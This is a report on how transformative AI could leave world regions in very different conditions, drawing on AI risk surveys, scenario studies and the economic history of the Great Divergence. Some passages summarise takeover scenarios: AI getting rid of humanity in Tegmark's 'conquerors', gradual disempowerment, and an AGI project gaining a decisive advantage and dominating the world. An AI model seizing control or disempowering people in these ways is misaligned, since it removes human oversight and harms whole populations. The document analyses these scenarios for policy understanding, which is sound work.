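# Geographically uneven aftermaths of transformative AI

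## What an uneven aftermath is

An uneven aftermath of transformative AI is a possible future in which AI transforms life in some parts of the world, has little effect on others, and does grave harm elsewhere. The idea draws on older research in economics on why some countries grew rich well before others, in the study of war on relations between states of very unequal strength, and in the study of catastrophic risk on how far a disaster spreads from where it starts. Discussing it requires a few terms, several of which writers use in more than one sense.

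### The vocabulary

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) proposed the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He offered the comparison with the two revolutions as a rough definition and added a more detailed test, which AI could pass in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a new technology that then drives a change of that size. It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or most of its wages in 2016. Or it could drive such a change directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

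The bar for calling AI transformative is high. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. The bar is also unclear. One objection in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is that it is far from obvious how the kinds of advances Karnofsky listed would cause a change on that scale.

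Karnofsky's wording also leaves open how many places have to change. Pay differs so much between countries that AI could take over work worth half of the world's wages while most workers' jobs stayed the same. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average white-collar worker earns $7,778 a month in the United States and $1,740 in India, after adjustment for local prices.

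*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, here means AI able to do essentially all the economically valuable work that people can do. Restrepo (2025) uses nearly this sense in *We Won't be Missed*, an economic model of growth after AGI. Other writers define AGI by cognitive ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AI to equal or surpass a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at using them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis with over 100 expert contributors, likewise refer to all or almost all *cognitive* tasks. The choice of definition matters a good deal in a farming country such as Mozambique, where agriculture employs 73% of workers. An AI that reasoned as well as any graduate would satisfy the cognitive definitions but might still be unable to weed a field.

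*Superintelligence* is a stronger term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Karnofsky quotes, uses it for a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". The glossary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines it in more political terms, as AI that can substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity, including economic, scientific and military ones. AI could be transformative without being general or superintelligent if it were good enough at a few important things.

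*Compute* means the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI. Some papers, such as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), also count the electricity. Software can cross a border in seconds, but a data centre needs land and power in a particular place. In Restrepo's model, output growth after AGI comes from the expansion of compute, so the location and ownership of data centres would matter a great deal to how uneven the aftermath is.

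*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from where it was invented to other places, by sale, copying or learning. Its speed depends on the receiving society as well as on the technology. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique of AI risk scenarios, Jedlička (2026) expects AI to spread at different speeds because the European Union regulates it strictly, China has its own binding rules and the United States relies on voluntary measures.

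*Coupling* is the strength of the links (trade, networks, disease, war, climate) through which events in one region change conditions in another. Tight coupling spreads both gains and disasters, so it is not obviously safer or better for weaker regions.

### Three things that can differ from place to place

A *patchwork outcome* is an aftermath in which regions of the world end up in different kinds of condition, not merely at different stages of the same change. Regions can differ in how much AI changes life there, who owns and controls the AI, and how much harm it does, and it helps to keep these differences separate.

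How far AI changes life depends partly on what people do for a living. Murugan and colleagues took estimates of how much of each occupation's work current AI could speed up and averaged them for 141 countries, weighting each occupation by the number of people it employs. Luxembourg, with its large finance sector, scored highest at 0.37. Burundi, where most people are subsistence farmers, scored lowest at 0.14. The share of white-collar workers alone accounts for 91% of the variation between countries. They give the example of call centres, where a productivity gain would disrupt India or the Philippines far more than a country with few such jobs. The scores don't forecast adoption, wages or job losses, and a high score may turn out to be good for a country.

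Using AI is different from owning or controlling it. If a country ran its hospitals, schools and tax offices on AI owned by a foreign company, that company or its government would set the price, decide what the system refuses to do, and be able to switch it off. Some of the owner's politics may also come with the product. Jedlička cites tests in which some Chinese models refused politically sensitive requests, in keeping with Chinese rules on content. Kanni Wignaraja, who directs the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) in Asia and the Pacific, was referring to this difference when she described a gap between "those shaping AI and those being shaped by it" in UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025).

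Harm is not closely tied to either of these. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society. All three can harm people who don't use AI. For example, a pathogen designed with the help of AI could infect people who had never touched a computer.

A region can therefore be harmed without being transformed, through lost income as well as through catastrophe. Remittances from migrant workers in Russia amount to 37% of Tajikistan's GDP. Tajikistan's own economy is less exposed to AI than average, but Russia's is highly exposed, and Tajikistan's exposure rises above average once Murugan and colleagues count remittances. Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador similarly depend on remittances from the United States. Exposure can mean higher productivity as well as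 fewer jobs, so this doesn't demonstrate a loss, but it does show that a shock to workers in Moscow could affect villages where nobody uses AI.

Exclusion is another route to an uneven aftermath. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue that lenders, insurers and buyers who hand decisions to AI will favour people whose identity and transactions a machine can verify. A street trader with no digital records would lose her access to credit, even though AI had not taken over her work. The refusal would leave her with even fewer records to show the next lender. The weak point of this hypothesis is that AI might also make informal traders easier to assess. Mongolia's AI-driven credit scoring, one of the success stories in UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, has brought more than $70 million in small loans to nearly 4,000 businesses.

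The "region" in these distinctions can be a province, a city or a social class as well as a country. For each, one can ask how far AI has changed life there, who controls the AI and who has come to harm. AI use varies within the United States as well as between countries. Anthropic (2025), an American AI developer, reports that people in the District of Columbia used its Claude models at 3.82 times the rate that the district's population would predict. Lechuga López and Lara expect exclusion to follow class lines, so that a wealthy family in a poor country stays connected to the AI economy while its poorer neighbours drop out of it. The remedies available within a country differ from those available between countries, because people in one country usually share a tax system, a legal system and the right to move, while people on either side of a border usually do not. This difference may be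 small where a national government is weak or partial.

### A world in four regions

Later arguments in this report use a simple example, a world of 8 billion people in four regions. The leader owns frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The adopter uses AI that it mostly does not own, the bypassed region sees little change, and the stricken region has suffered a catastrophe. Incomes and scores for the four are in the section on how to compare such worlds.

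| Region | People | Change in daily life | Control over frontier AI | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.5 billion | Very large | Owns it | Limited |
| Adopter | 3 billion | Large | Little; buys access | Limited |
| Bypassed | 4 billion | Small | None | Slow loss of income and influence |
| Stricken | 0.5 billion | Very large, through disaster | Little or none | Catastrophic |

In the leading country, AI does most office work and, through robots, much of the manual work. People live on a mix of dividends, public payments and wages from jobs that customers still want a person to do. Ministries use AI to draft laws and settle benefit claims. Medicine is excellent. The difficult political question is whether citizens can keep control of a state that no longer depends on their labour.

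People in the adopter region still mostly go to work, and doctors, teachers and clerks there use AI all day. Governments are quicker than they used to be, much as Singapore's has already cut the paperwork for new parents from about 120 minutes to 15. They also depend on the leader, and ministers know that a dispute over prices or politics could interrupt hospitals and tax offices.

Half of humanity lives in the bypassed region, where most people farm, trade or do informal work much as their parents did. People with a signal and a little money can use some AI on their phones. Foreign firms want little from the region besides its land and minerals, which is close to the worst case that Lechuga López and Lara describe. The region's governments raise little tax and have less and less bargaining power.

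In the stricken region, a disaster that AI caused or made possible has killed a great many people. It might have been an engineered epidemic, an automated war, or a failure of the systems that ran the power grid. Survivors queue for food and clean water. If the region has a government, it may be an emergency administration, a foreign one, or a group of local strongmen. The region may have been rich or poor before the disaster, and may have used a lot of AI or almost none.

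### A lasting patchwork or a delay

Thirty years after the leader's transformation, a visitor to these four regions could not tell from one trip whether the differences between them were a delay or a lasting patchwork. In a delay, the bypassed region later reaches the life the leader already has, the stricken region rebuilds, and all four end up in the same condition. In a lasting patchwork, the regions settle into different conditions and stay there. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a century's delay is permanent for everyone who lives through it, and later recovery does not bring back the dead.

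Recent history partly supports the expectation of a delay. UNDP notes that for much of the last half-century, many lower-income countries gradually closed the gap with richer ones through technology, trade and development. AI is also spreading quickly, and nearly 70% of its first 1.2 billion users live in developing countries. UNDP still warns that the gap could widen again, because poor countries are adopting AI more slowly and are more vulnerable to its side effects, though it adds that this is not inevitable. Anthropic cites the less encouraging precedent of electrification, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing, which came with a large divergence in living standards around the world.

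For a patchwork to last, something must keep the gap open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that if AI comes to accelerate its own development, firms or states with a small edge in technical skill could gain a large lead in capability and power. Jedlička points to lock-in, in which early choices become hard to undo. A political decision of 1846 settled the width of Britain's railway tracks, and he expects early choices about AI to bind later ones in a similar way. Lock-in better explains why regions might stay different than why some would stay poor, so it supports only part of the case for a lasting patchwork. The following sections examine whether a lasting patchwork or a delay is more likely.

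### Data, models and conjecture

Some parts of the subject rest on data. Economic historians have measured how incomes diverged after the industrial revolution, and researchers can count chips, data centres and users today. But these measurements also involve a good deal of judgement. Murugan and colleagues take their employment figures from national statistical offices, but their exposure scores come from a model that other researchers trained on 1,640 workers' opinions, adjusted by experts, about which tasks a machine could do. China, Canada and Saudi Arabia are missing from the sample.

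Claims about how AI's effects would spread between countries rest mostly on models. In the model in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026), geopolitical fragmentation reduces welfare 4 to 8.8 times as much in countries that lag in AI as in countries that lead. This result is driven by the assumptions that lagging countries depend more on imported AI capital and that their firms face tighter limits on borrowing against collateral. The ratio is consistent with an asymmetry that economists had documented by 2013, which gives some support to the borrowing assumption but none to the AI assumption.

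The rest is conjecture, including the most dramatic parts: whether a leader would use its advantage to dominate others, whether a catastrophe would stay in the region where it began, and whether people the AI economy no longer needed could regain any influence over it. Past wars, epidemics and empires offer comparisons, but in none of them could machines do most of the work. The four regions are also conjecture. Their populations are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has estimated how likely such a division of the world would be.

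## Why most accounts give the whole world one outcome

Much of the best-known writing on life after advanced AI classifies whole worlds as good or bad, and seldom describes one that is good in some places and terrible in others. This is partly because of what the writers chose to evaluate.

### What the main schemes score

The physicist Max Tegmark imagined twelve futures in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a line for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank Tegmark co-founded. In the "egalitarian utopia", humans, cyborgs and uploads (human minds copied onto computers) live together in peace after abolishing property and introducing a guaranteed income. In "conquerors", AI takes control and gets rid of humanity. In "1984", a human-led surveillance state permanently halts progress toward superintelligence. The book gives each scenario one answer,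 sometimes "mixed", to each of the same few questions, such as whether humans exist, are in control, and are safe and happy.

Some of these futures only make sense if they cover the whole planet. A "1984" state that governed half of the world would leave the other half free to build what it had banned. Other scenarios are global only for simplicity. One country could abolish property and pay everyone an income while its neighbours did neither. The leader in the four-region world might resemble Tegmark's "enslaved god", where people confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce enormous wealth. Life in the bypassed region, where little has changed, would not resemble any of the twelve.

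Bostrom's *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. The definition covers who has the final say but leaves open how people live. A singleton could rule over rich and poor provinces for centuries, as many empires did. It is easy to move from "one winner" to "one outcome" without noticing that the second claim needs its own argument.

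Bostrom also drew up a scheme that does have a place for regional disasters. In *Existential Risks* (2002) he classed risks by scope and by intensity. A risk could be personal, local or global in scope, and its intensity could be endurable or terminal, where terminal meant death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. He gave an example for each combination but the last:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
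|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

In Bostrom's grid, the stricken region belongs in the same cell as genocide. Bostrom drew the grid to single out the bottom right corner, and later writers on AI risk have mostly focused on that corner. A 2013 version has finer steps of severity and adds harms that last for generations, so it could also include a region that never recovers.

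A *probability of doom*, often written p(doom), is a single estimate for the whole world. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, collects other estimates from a series of interviews. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, a figure he finds absurdly high.

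Suppose AI were certain to kill all half a billion people in the stricken region and nobody else. P(doom) would be zero. If AI instead had a 6.25% chance of killing all 8 billion people and would otherwise kill nobody, the expected number of deaths would be the same, but p(doom) would be 6.25%. Bostrom and others would defend the different scores because extinction also prevents all later generations from existing. Even so, a reader who saw only the zero would not know that half a billion people were going to die.

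### What the surveys asked

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has put a similar question to far more people by surveying researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The first round had 352 respondents, the 2022 round 738 and the 2023 round 2,778. The latest results, collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026, appear in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. About a tenth of the people contacted replied, and 1,489 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity. According to SMARTmania, the median estimate was 10% and the mean 18%.

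The respondents disagreed widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports a 25th percentile of 1% and a 75th percentile of 25%, and concludes that researchers in the field cannot agree on anything. The median in 2023 was 5%, but that does not show that researchers became twice as worried in a year. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey used four versions of the question about outcomes like extinction, and one of them already had a median of 10%.

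The unit in the 2023 wording is the human species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces one version, which was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who expected the four-region world would have trouble answering. In that world the species survives and at least one region still runs its own affairs, but more than half of humanity has lost most of its influence. The wording doesn't specify how many people, or which ones, would have to lose power for the species to count as disempowered.

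AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible overall long-run effects on humanity. These ranged from extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to extremely bad, such as extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 68.3% of respondents in the 2023 edition thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

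Dividing up 100% in this way lets people express doubt about which world will come, but not the expectation that conditions will differ within that world. Someone certain of the four-region world could reasonably put all 100% on "on balance good" because of the adopter region's 3 billion people, while someone with the same forecast might choose "on balance bad" because of the deaths in the stricken region. "More or less neutral" is especially unhelpful, since it covers both a world in which little happened and one in which great gains offset a great disaster.

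Answers to these surveys depend on the wording and on who replies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that two descriptions of human-level AI produced median dates more than 69 years apart. One described the full automation of labour, and the other described machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a version of the extinction question was around 50%, ten times the researchers' 2023 median, although the audience had chosen to attend and the wording differed slightly. A question about one's own country, or about farmers in Mozambique, might therefore draw quite different answers from one about humanity.

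### Accounts that let places differ

Tegmark's own list in *Life 3.0* has one exception, the "libertarian utopia", which divides the Earth into zones. Property rights keep the peace between humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences. Machine zones contain robot-run factories and computing facilities, and no biological life. In mixed zones, people live alongside robots and human-machine hybrids. Human-only zones ban machines with human-level intelligence or above, and life there resembles today's, but people are richer and have better medicine.

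These zones are close to a patchwork outcome, but a mild one. Poverty has mostly disappeared even from the human-only zones, and no zone has suffered a catastrophe. People can also choose where to live, which the 4 billion in the bypassed region mostly could not do. Tegmark doubts that the arrangement would last, since machines far more capable than people might stop respecting human property.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has produced the most explicit set of scenarios in which some countries gain and others lose. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents eight scenarios based on two variables. The first is whether a single actor leads AGI development or several race closely. The second is whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives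 because development stops. In one scenario, democracies restrict the sale of advanced chips and their lead over China and Russia widens. In another, "Cold War 2", the United States and China remain roughly equal, and each tries to lock other nations into using its AGI.

Those other nations, however, have no column of their own. Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth result, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain over the rest of the world. It would be the closest match to the four-region example, but they folded it into the first two results because they judged that such gains usually favour one side. The scenarios come from a literature review and 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts, and the team chose them for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood. The missing column is therefore not evidence that the rest of the world would be unaffected.

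Security officials do sometimes treat falling behind as a danger in itself. The list of national and global risks in *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, includes both attacks by rogue actors and the relative economic and military decline of some nations because they adopt AI slowly or inadequately.

Jedlička makes the most direct argument against a uniform future. He criticises accounts of *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence little by little as institutions come to rely on AI, because they assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere. One of them, by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), ends in disempowerment that is "global and permanent". Jedlička thinks it more likely that paths will branch. The European Union's social security and worker protection may help it absorb job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party's hold over the economy may let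 it slow or redirect AI. He argues from institutions and gives no probabilities for the branches. His main cases are the United States, the European Union and China, so his argument supports differences among powerful regions better than it supports a future in which AI bypasses half the world.

### Four explanations

One explanation is that existential risk is global by definition. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many AI experts signed, concerns "the risk of extinction from AI". In Scripps News's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the danger as "literally everyone on the planet dying". If everyone dies, the outcome does not differ by region. Critics cited in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that focusing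 on existential risk distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Those harms fall on some people much more than on others.

But the definition doesn't explain why Tegmark's utopias cover the whole planet, or why AI Impacts asked about good effects on humanity as a whole.

Many authors also expect a fast *takeoff*, a rapid rise from human-level AI to something far more capable, and think it would produce one winner. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, for example, presents access to AI capabilities as the single factor that overwhelmingly determines which states come out ahead. On this view, once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the leader's advantage can only grow.

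Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its author describes as work in progress, explains how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, even if nobody planned one. The project decides whose instructions the AGI follows, and by default it follows those of the project's own board. If progress then accelerates enough, the project soon has superintelligence, which gives it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. It might then automate over 99% of the economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival.

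According to the note, the acceleration would have to be fast, continue for a long time and depend little on outsiders, and nobody knows whether it would. A government could seize a private company before it became too powerful. Other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed for making chips, until the leader shared its *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained AI). Competitors might also catch up. The note therefore presents a single winner as a possibility, while the other text takes it as a firm premise.

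The assumption of a fast takeoff with a single winner can't fully explain why most accounts give the whole world one outcome. Accounts of gradual disempowerment don't assume a fast takeoff, yet Jedlička points out that at least one of them ends with the entire world in the same condition. A single winner also doesn't guarantee that every country fares the same. Forethought recommends that countries outside the project receive major benefits and credible promises of sovereignty, which would be unnecessary if they were certain to share the winner's fortunes.

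A third possibility is that a single economy is easier to model. In a simple growth model, one economy has one stock of capital, and the modeller solves for how much people save. With four regions there are four stocks, and lending by some regions must equal borrowing by the others, so saving in each region affects interest rates in the rest. If regions can also copy or threaten one another, the modeller needs game theory as well. Scenario writers have a similar difficulty. If a region can end up transformed, little changed or stricken, there are three possible worlds when every region shares one outcome and 81 when four regions vary independently.

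This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference. The closest thing to documentary support is a model of self-improving AI by Ishizaki and Sugiyama (2025), which, as Jedlička notes, "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions" other than limited resources. That model leaves out society, which isn't quite the same as leaving out regions. Economists have also built models in which some countries lead in AI and others lag, including the one on geopolitical fragmentation, so the difficulty can be overcome. The explanation hardly applies to surveys, where asking about poor countries would be little harder than asking about humanity.

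The last explanation, which is partly documented, is where authors live. The 2023 survey paper lists nine authors, seven with affiliations in the United States, one in Germany and one in the United Kingdom. The Future of Life Institute's staff work across the United States and Europe. People in these places might easily picture the aftermath happening to everyone roughly as it happens to them.

We know where these writers are based, but the effect on their work is an inference, and the evidence is mixed. UNDP's warnings of a new divergence came from officials concerned with Asia and the Pacific, as this explanation would predict. But RAND is American, and it wrote scenarios in which countries fare very differently. Its position shows in whose gains it counted, since it wrote to help American policymakers prepare and measured results by the power of the United States and its rivals.

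### When one outcome is the right description

The best defence of giving the whole world one outcome is that it is accurate when regions are so strongly coupled that events in any one quickly decide conditions in all the others. Describing regions separately would then add nothing. For this to hold, whatever determines the outcome would have to reach every region and leave them all in similar conditions.

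The second requirement is easy to overlook because a change in one place can cause a different change in another. For example, job losses in Russia would reduce remittances to Tajikistan, but Russia's productivity gains would not reach Tajikistan through remittances.

A toy calculation suggests how strongly regions might have to be linked for one outcome to describe them all. Suppose that without any links, conditions on an arbitrary scale would be +10 in the leader region, +5 in the adopter, 0 in the bypassed region and −10 in the stricken one, with a population-weighted world average of about +1.9. If links close a fraction *c* of each region's gap to that average, a region that starts at *x* ends up at (1 − *c*)*x* + 1.9*c*. At *c* = 0.5, the leader is at about +6 and the stricken region at about −4. The stricken region stays below zero until *c* reaches roughly 0.84. So even if links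 closed half of every gap, "good on balance" would be a poor description of the stricken region.

Links between regions need not average out their conditions. A sufficiently lethal and contagious pathogen could reduce every region to the level of the worst, with extinction as the extreme case. Such a disaster would make conditions similar everywhere it reached, so the only doubt is how far it would spread. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that an attempt to engineer a virus capable of wiping out humanity would more likely fail than succeed. An attempt that fell short of extinction could still leave an uneven world by devastating one region and sparing others.

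A world government is assumed to reach everyone, but whether people lived in similar conditions would depend on how it chose to treat them. Forethought prefers that a coalition of democracies govern the first AGI project, partly because going from one ruler to a hundred million people increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one. That argument is about the diversity of moral views among those in charge. It gives no assurance about living standards for the billions outside the coalition, who would depend on the government's generosity or its earlier promises.

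For strong coupling to spread a good outcome worldwide, cheap medicine, income and some control over AI would have to reach the poorest regions before the gap with richer regions became permanent. Lower-income countries have partly caught up over the past half-century, which gives some support to the case for a single world outcome, but many of them had labour that richer countries wanted to buy, and AI could remove that advantage.

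## What the industrial Great Divergence shows

The partial catch-up of the past half-century followed a much longer period in which rich and poor countries moved apart. Historians use the term *Great Divergence* for the gap that opened between industrialising north-western Europe and most of the rest of the world. It is the best-documented case of a technological revolution reaching some regions generations before others. It is also the obvious precedent for expecting AI to divide the world, as the title of UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* suggests.

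### Two centuries of incomes

The economist Angus Maddison spent decades estimating income per head in past centuries, and the Maddison Project continues his work. The figures below come from an update by Bolt and van Zanden and are in 2011 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. The last two columns come from simple division.

| Year | Britain | China | India | Britain ÷ China | Britain ÷ India |
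|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 3,306 | 1,070 | no estimate | 3.1 | – |
| 1850 | 4,332 | 858 | 947 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 1900 | 7,594 | 972 | 955 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| 1950 | 11,061 | 799 | 987 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| 1990 | 26,189 | 2,982 | 2,087 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| 2016 | 37,334 | 12,569 | 6,125 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

Between 1850 and 1950, British income per head grew about two and a half times, while India's rose by 4% and China's fell slightly. The gap opened mostly because Britain grew while India and China stagnated. Worldwide, the richest countries were about five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times in 1950, according to Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*.

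The ratio of British to Chinese income per head was almost the same in 2016 as in 1820. China's experience therefore looks like a very long delay, though someone looking at the figures in 1950 would have had good reason to think the split permanent. By 2016 Britain was no longer the leader, and American income per head was more than four times China's.

The income gap between regions already existed in 1820. Bolt and van Zanden estimate that income per head that year was $2,307 in Western Europe, $929 in South and Southeast Asia and $800 in sub-Saharan Africa. They trace much of this gap to gradual growth around the North Sea, where income per head had tripled since 1347. UNDP, by contrast, describes a world in 1800 with "almost no income gap" between regions.

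All the early figures are rough. Bolt and van Zanden give their estimates for South and Southeast Asia in 1820 and 1870 the lowest of four quality grades, which means they rest on proxies. *China's GDP Per Capita from the Han Dynasty to Communist Times*, a critical survey of such work, calls estimates in international dollars unfit for measuring China's income in imperial times. But the later gap is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were far off. If Chinese income in 1950 had been double the estimate, Britain's would still have been seven times as high.

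### Why Britain and not the Yangzi delta

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz compared England with the Yangzi delta, the rich region around modern Shanghai, rather than with all of China. He argued that the two had similar living standards and equally developed markets until late in the eighteenth century, and that both were running short of land. Britain escaped the shortage by using coal that lay close to its towns and land in the Americas, where enslaved people grew its cotton and sugar. China's main coal deposits were far from the delta. Pomeranz calculated that replacing Britain's American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken more than 20 million acres of pasture.

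Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, agree that the right comparison is between leading regions, since China had 138 million people in 1700 and the Netherlands 1.9 million. That year, China's income per head was 55% of that of Europe's leader, while its richest region was still roughly level. But they date the split from about 1700, too early for steam or American cotton to have caused it. Their figure for China's richest region also assumes that some part of the country was always 75% richer than the national average.

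Bolt and van Zanden report that Chinese income per head fell by about a third during the eighteenth century, so the gap with Britain may at first have owed more to Chinese decline than to British invention. Coal and colonies better explain why the gap then grew so wide.

Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), attributes the divergence to prices. British labour was expensive and British coal was cheap, so machines that used coal and capital to save labour were profitable there and not elsewhere. He estimated the return on a spinning jenny, an early machine that let one person spin many threads at once, at about 38% a year in England, 2.5% in France and below zero in India. On this account, Indian manufacturers did not adopt the jenny because it would have lost money at Indian wages, not because they were slow to see its value. Jane Humphries and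 Benjamin Schneider dispute the premise that British labour was expensive, finding that English hand-spinners, mostly women and children, earned very little.

Other economists see institutions as the main cause. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, in *Reversal of Fortune* (2002), found that among places Europeans colonised, those that were richest in 1500 tend to be poorer today. Geography alone can't easily explain this, since it did not change. They argue that colonisers extracted wealth from populous, prosperous places, while settlers in emptier ones secured property rights for themselves. This explanation fits India and North America well. It is less useful for China, which fell behind without becoming a colony, and it does not explain why industry began in Britain.

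Historians who stress empire point to the profits of slavery, captive markets and cheap raw materials. Spain and Portugal also had large empires but did not industrialise early, so an empire was not enough on its own. It could still have helped a country that already had coal, capital and skilled mechanics. These accounts are largely compatible, and historians mainly disagree about how much each factor contributed.

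### India's lost manufacturing

India missed out on industrial growth and also lost existing industry. In the early eighteenth century, its weavers sold cotton cloth across much of the world. The historian Paul Bairoch estimated that India, including today's Pakistan and Bangladesh, made about a quarter of the world's manufactures in 1750 and about 2% in 1900. Its share fell partly because factory output grew so much elsewhere, but by his estimates India's manufacturing per head also fell steeply.

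Competition from machines caused much of the damage to India's textile industry. British mills spun yarn so cheaply that Indian hand-spinners could not compete. Lancashire took over India's export markets for cloth and then, as railways spread inland after the 1850s, more than half of the Indian market. *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2008) argues that Indian cloth was already losing its price advantage when the mills arrived, because farming suffered as the Mughal empire broke up, which made grain more expensive and pushed up weavers' wages.

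Political power had the same effect. In the early eighteenth century Parliament banned most printed cottons from Britain, which gave British manufacturers a protected market. The East India Company, which controlled Bengal's revenues from 1765, used its position to make weavers sell to it at low prices. India could not protect its own industry because Britain set its tariffs. When the colonial government taxed imported cloth for revenue in the 1890s, it put a matching tax on cloth from Indian mills so that Lancashire would not lose sales.

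India faced the imports and foreign rule at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The Ottoman Empire was never a colony but also lost much of its textile industry to British goods, so competition could do great harm without conquest. Japan's experience suggests that self-government helped. Foreign powers forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s and limited its tariffs by treaty, but its own government imported machinery and set up model factories. In Bolt and van Zanden's figures, Japanese income per head rose from $1,580 in 1870 to $3,334 in 1930, while India's rose from $850 to $1,157.

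Some historians, notably Tirthankar Roy, think the story of ruin is exaggerated. Many handloom weavers survived by buying cheap machine-made yarn, Indian families paid less for clothes, and Indian businessmen opened mills in Bombay from the 1850s. Average income was nearly the same in 1900 as in 1850, but that average could hide losses for some people, since spinners who lost their living gained little from cheaper clothes. In the four-region world, nineteenth-century India would be closer to the bypassed region, which slowly loses income and influence, than to the stricken one.

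### Technology that arrives but stays thin

Poor countries did eventually get steam power, railways, telephones and electricity, but this did not close the income gap with rich countries. To examine why, Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, followed 25 technologies in 132 countries over two centuries and separated two aspects of diffusion. The *adoption lag* is how long a technology takes to arrive in a country after its invention. The *intensity of use* is how much of it people there eventually use, relative to the size of the economy. On a graph of usage over time, a longer lag moves the curve to the right and a lower intensity moves it down.

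They found that poor countries now get new technologies much sooner than they once did, and closer to when rich countries get them, but fall further short of rich countries than before in how much they use them.

Simplified arithmetic shows how the productivity gap between countries can widen even when technology arrives sooner. Suppose the best available technology improves by 2% a year, and a follower country adopts everything *D* years late and uses it at a fraction *a* of the leader's intensity. The leader's productivity is then about 1.02^*D* ÷ *a* times the follower's. With a 50-year lag and 90% intensity, this ratio is about 3.0. With a 10-year lag and 30% intensity, it is about 4.1.

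Comin and Mestieri put their measured lags and intensities into a growth model and compared the results with actual incomes. Slow arrival accounts for a significant part of the nineteenth-century divergence, and low intensity accounts for the twentieth-century divergence. In a working-paper version, they estimate that changes in lags and intensity explain 80% of the divergence since 1820. According to a summary quoted on the Japanese blog himaginary (2013), their numbers can account for a 3.2-fold increase in the income gap.

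The 80% figure is an accounting result that depends on the model. It does not explain why people in poor countries use less of each technology. Low income is one likely reason, and poor schooling, unreliable power, weak courts and the cheap labour in Allen's explanation could also reduce use. So the finding is compatible with every explanation in the previous pages except the simplest one, that poor countries are poor because new technology has not reached them.

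### Slow catch-up since the 1990s

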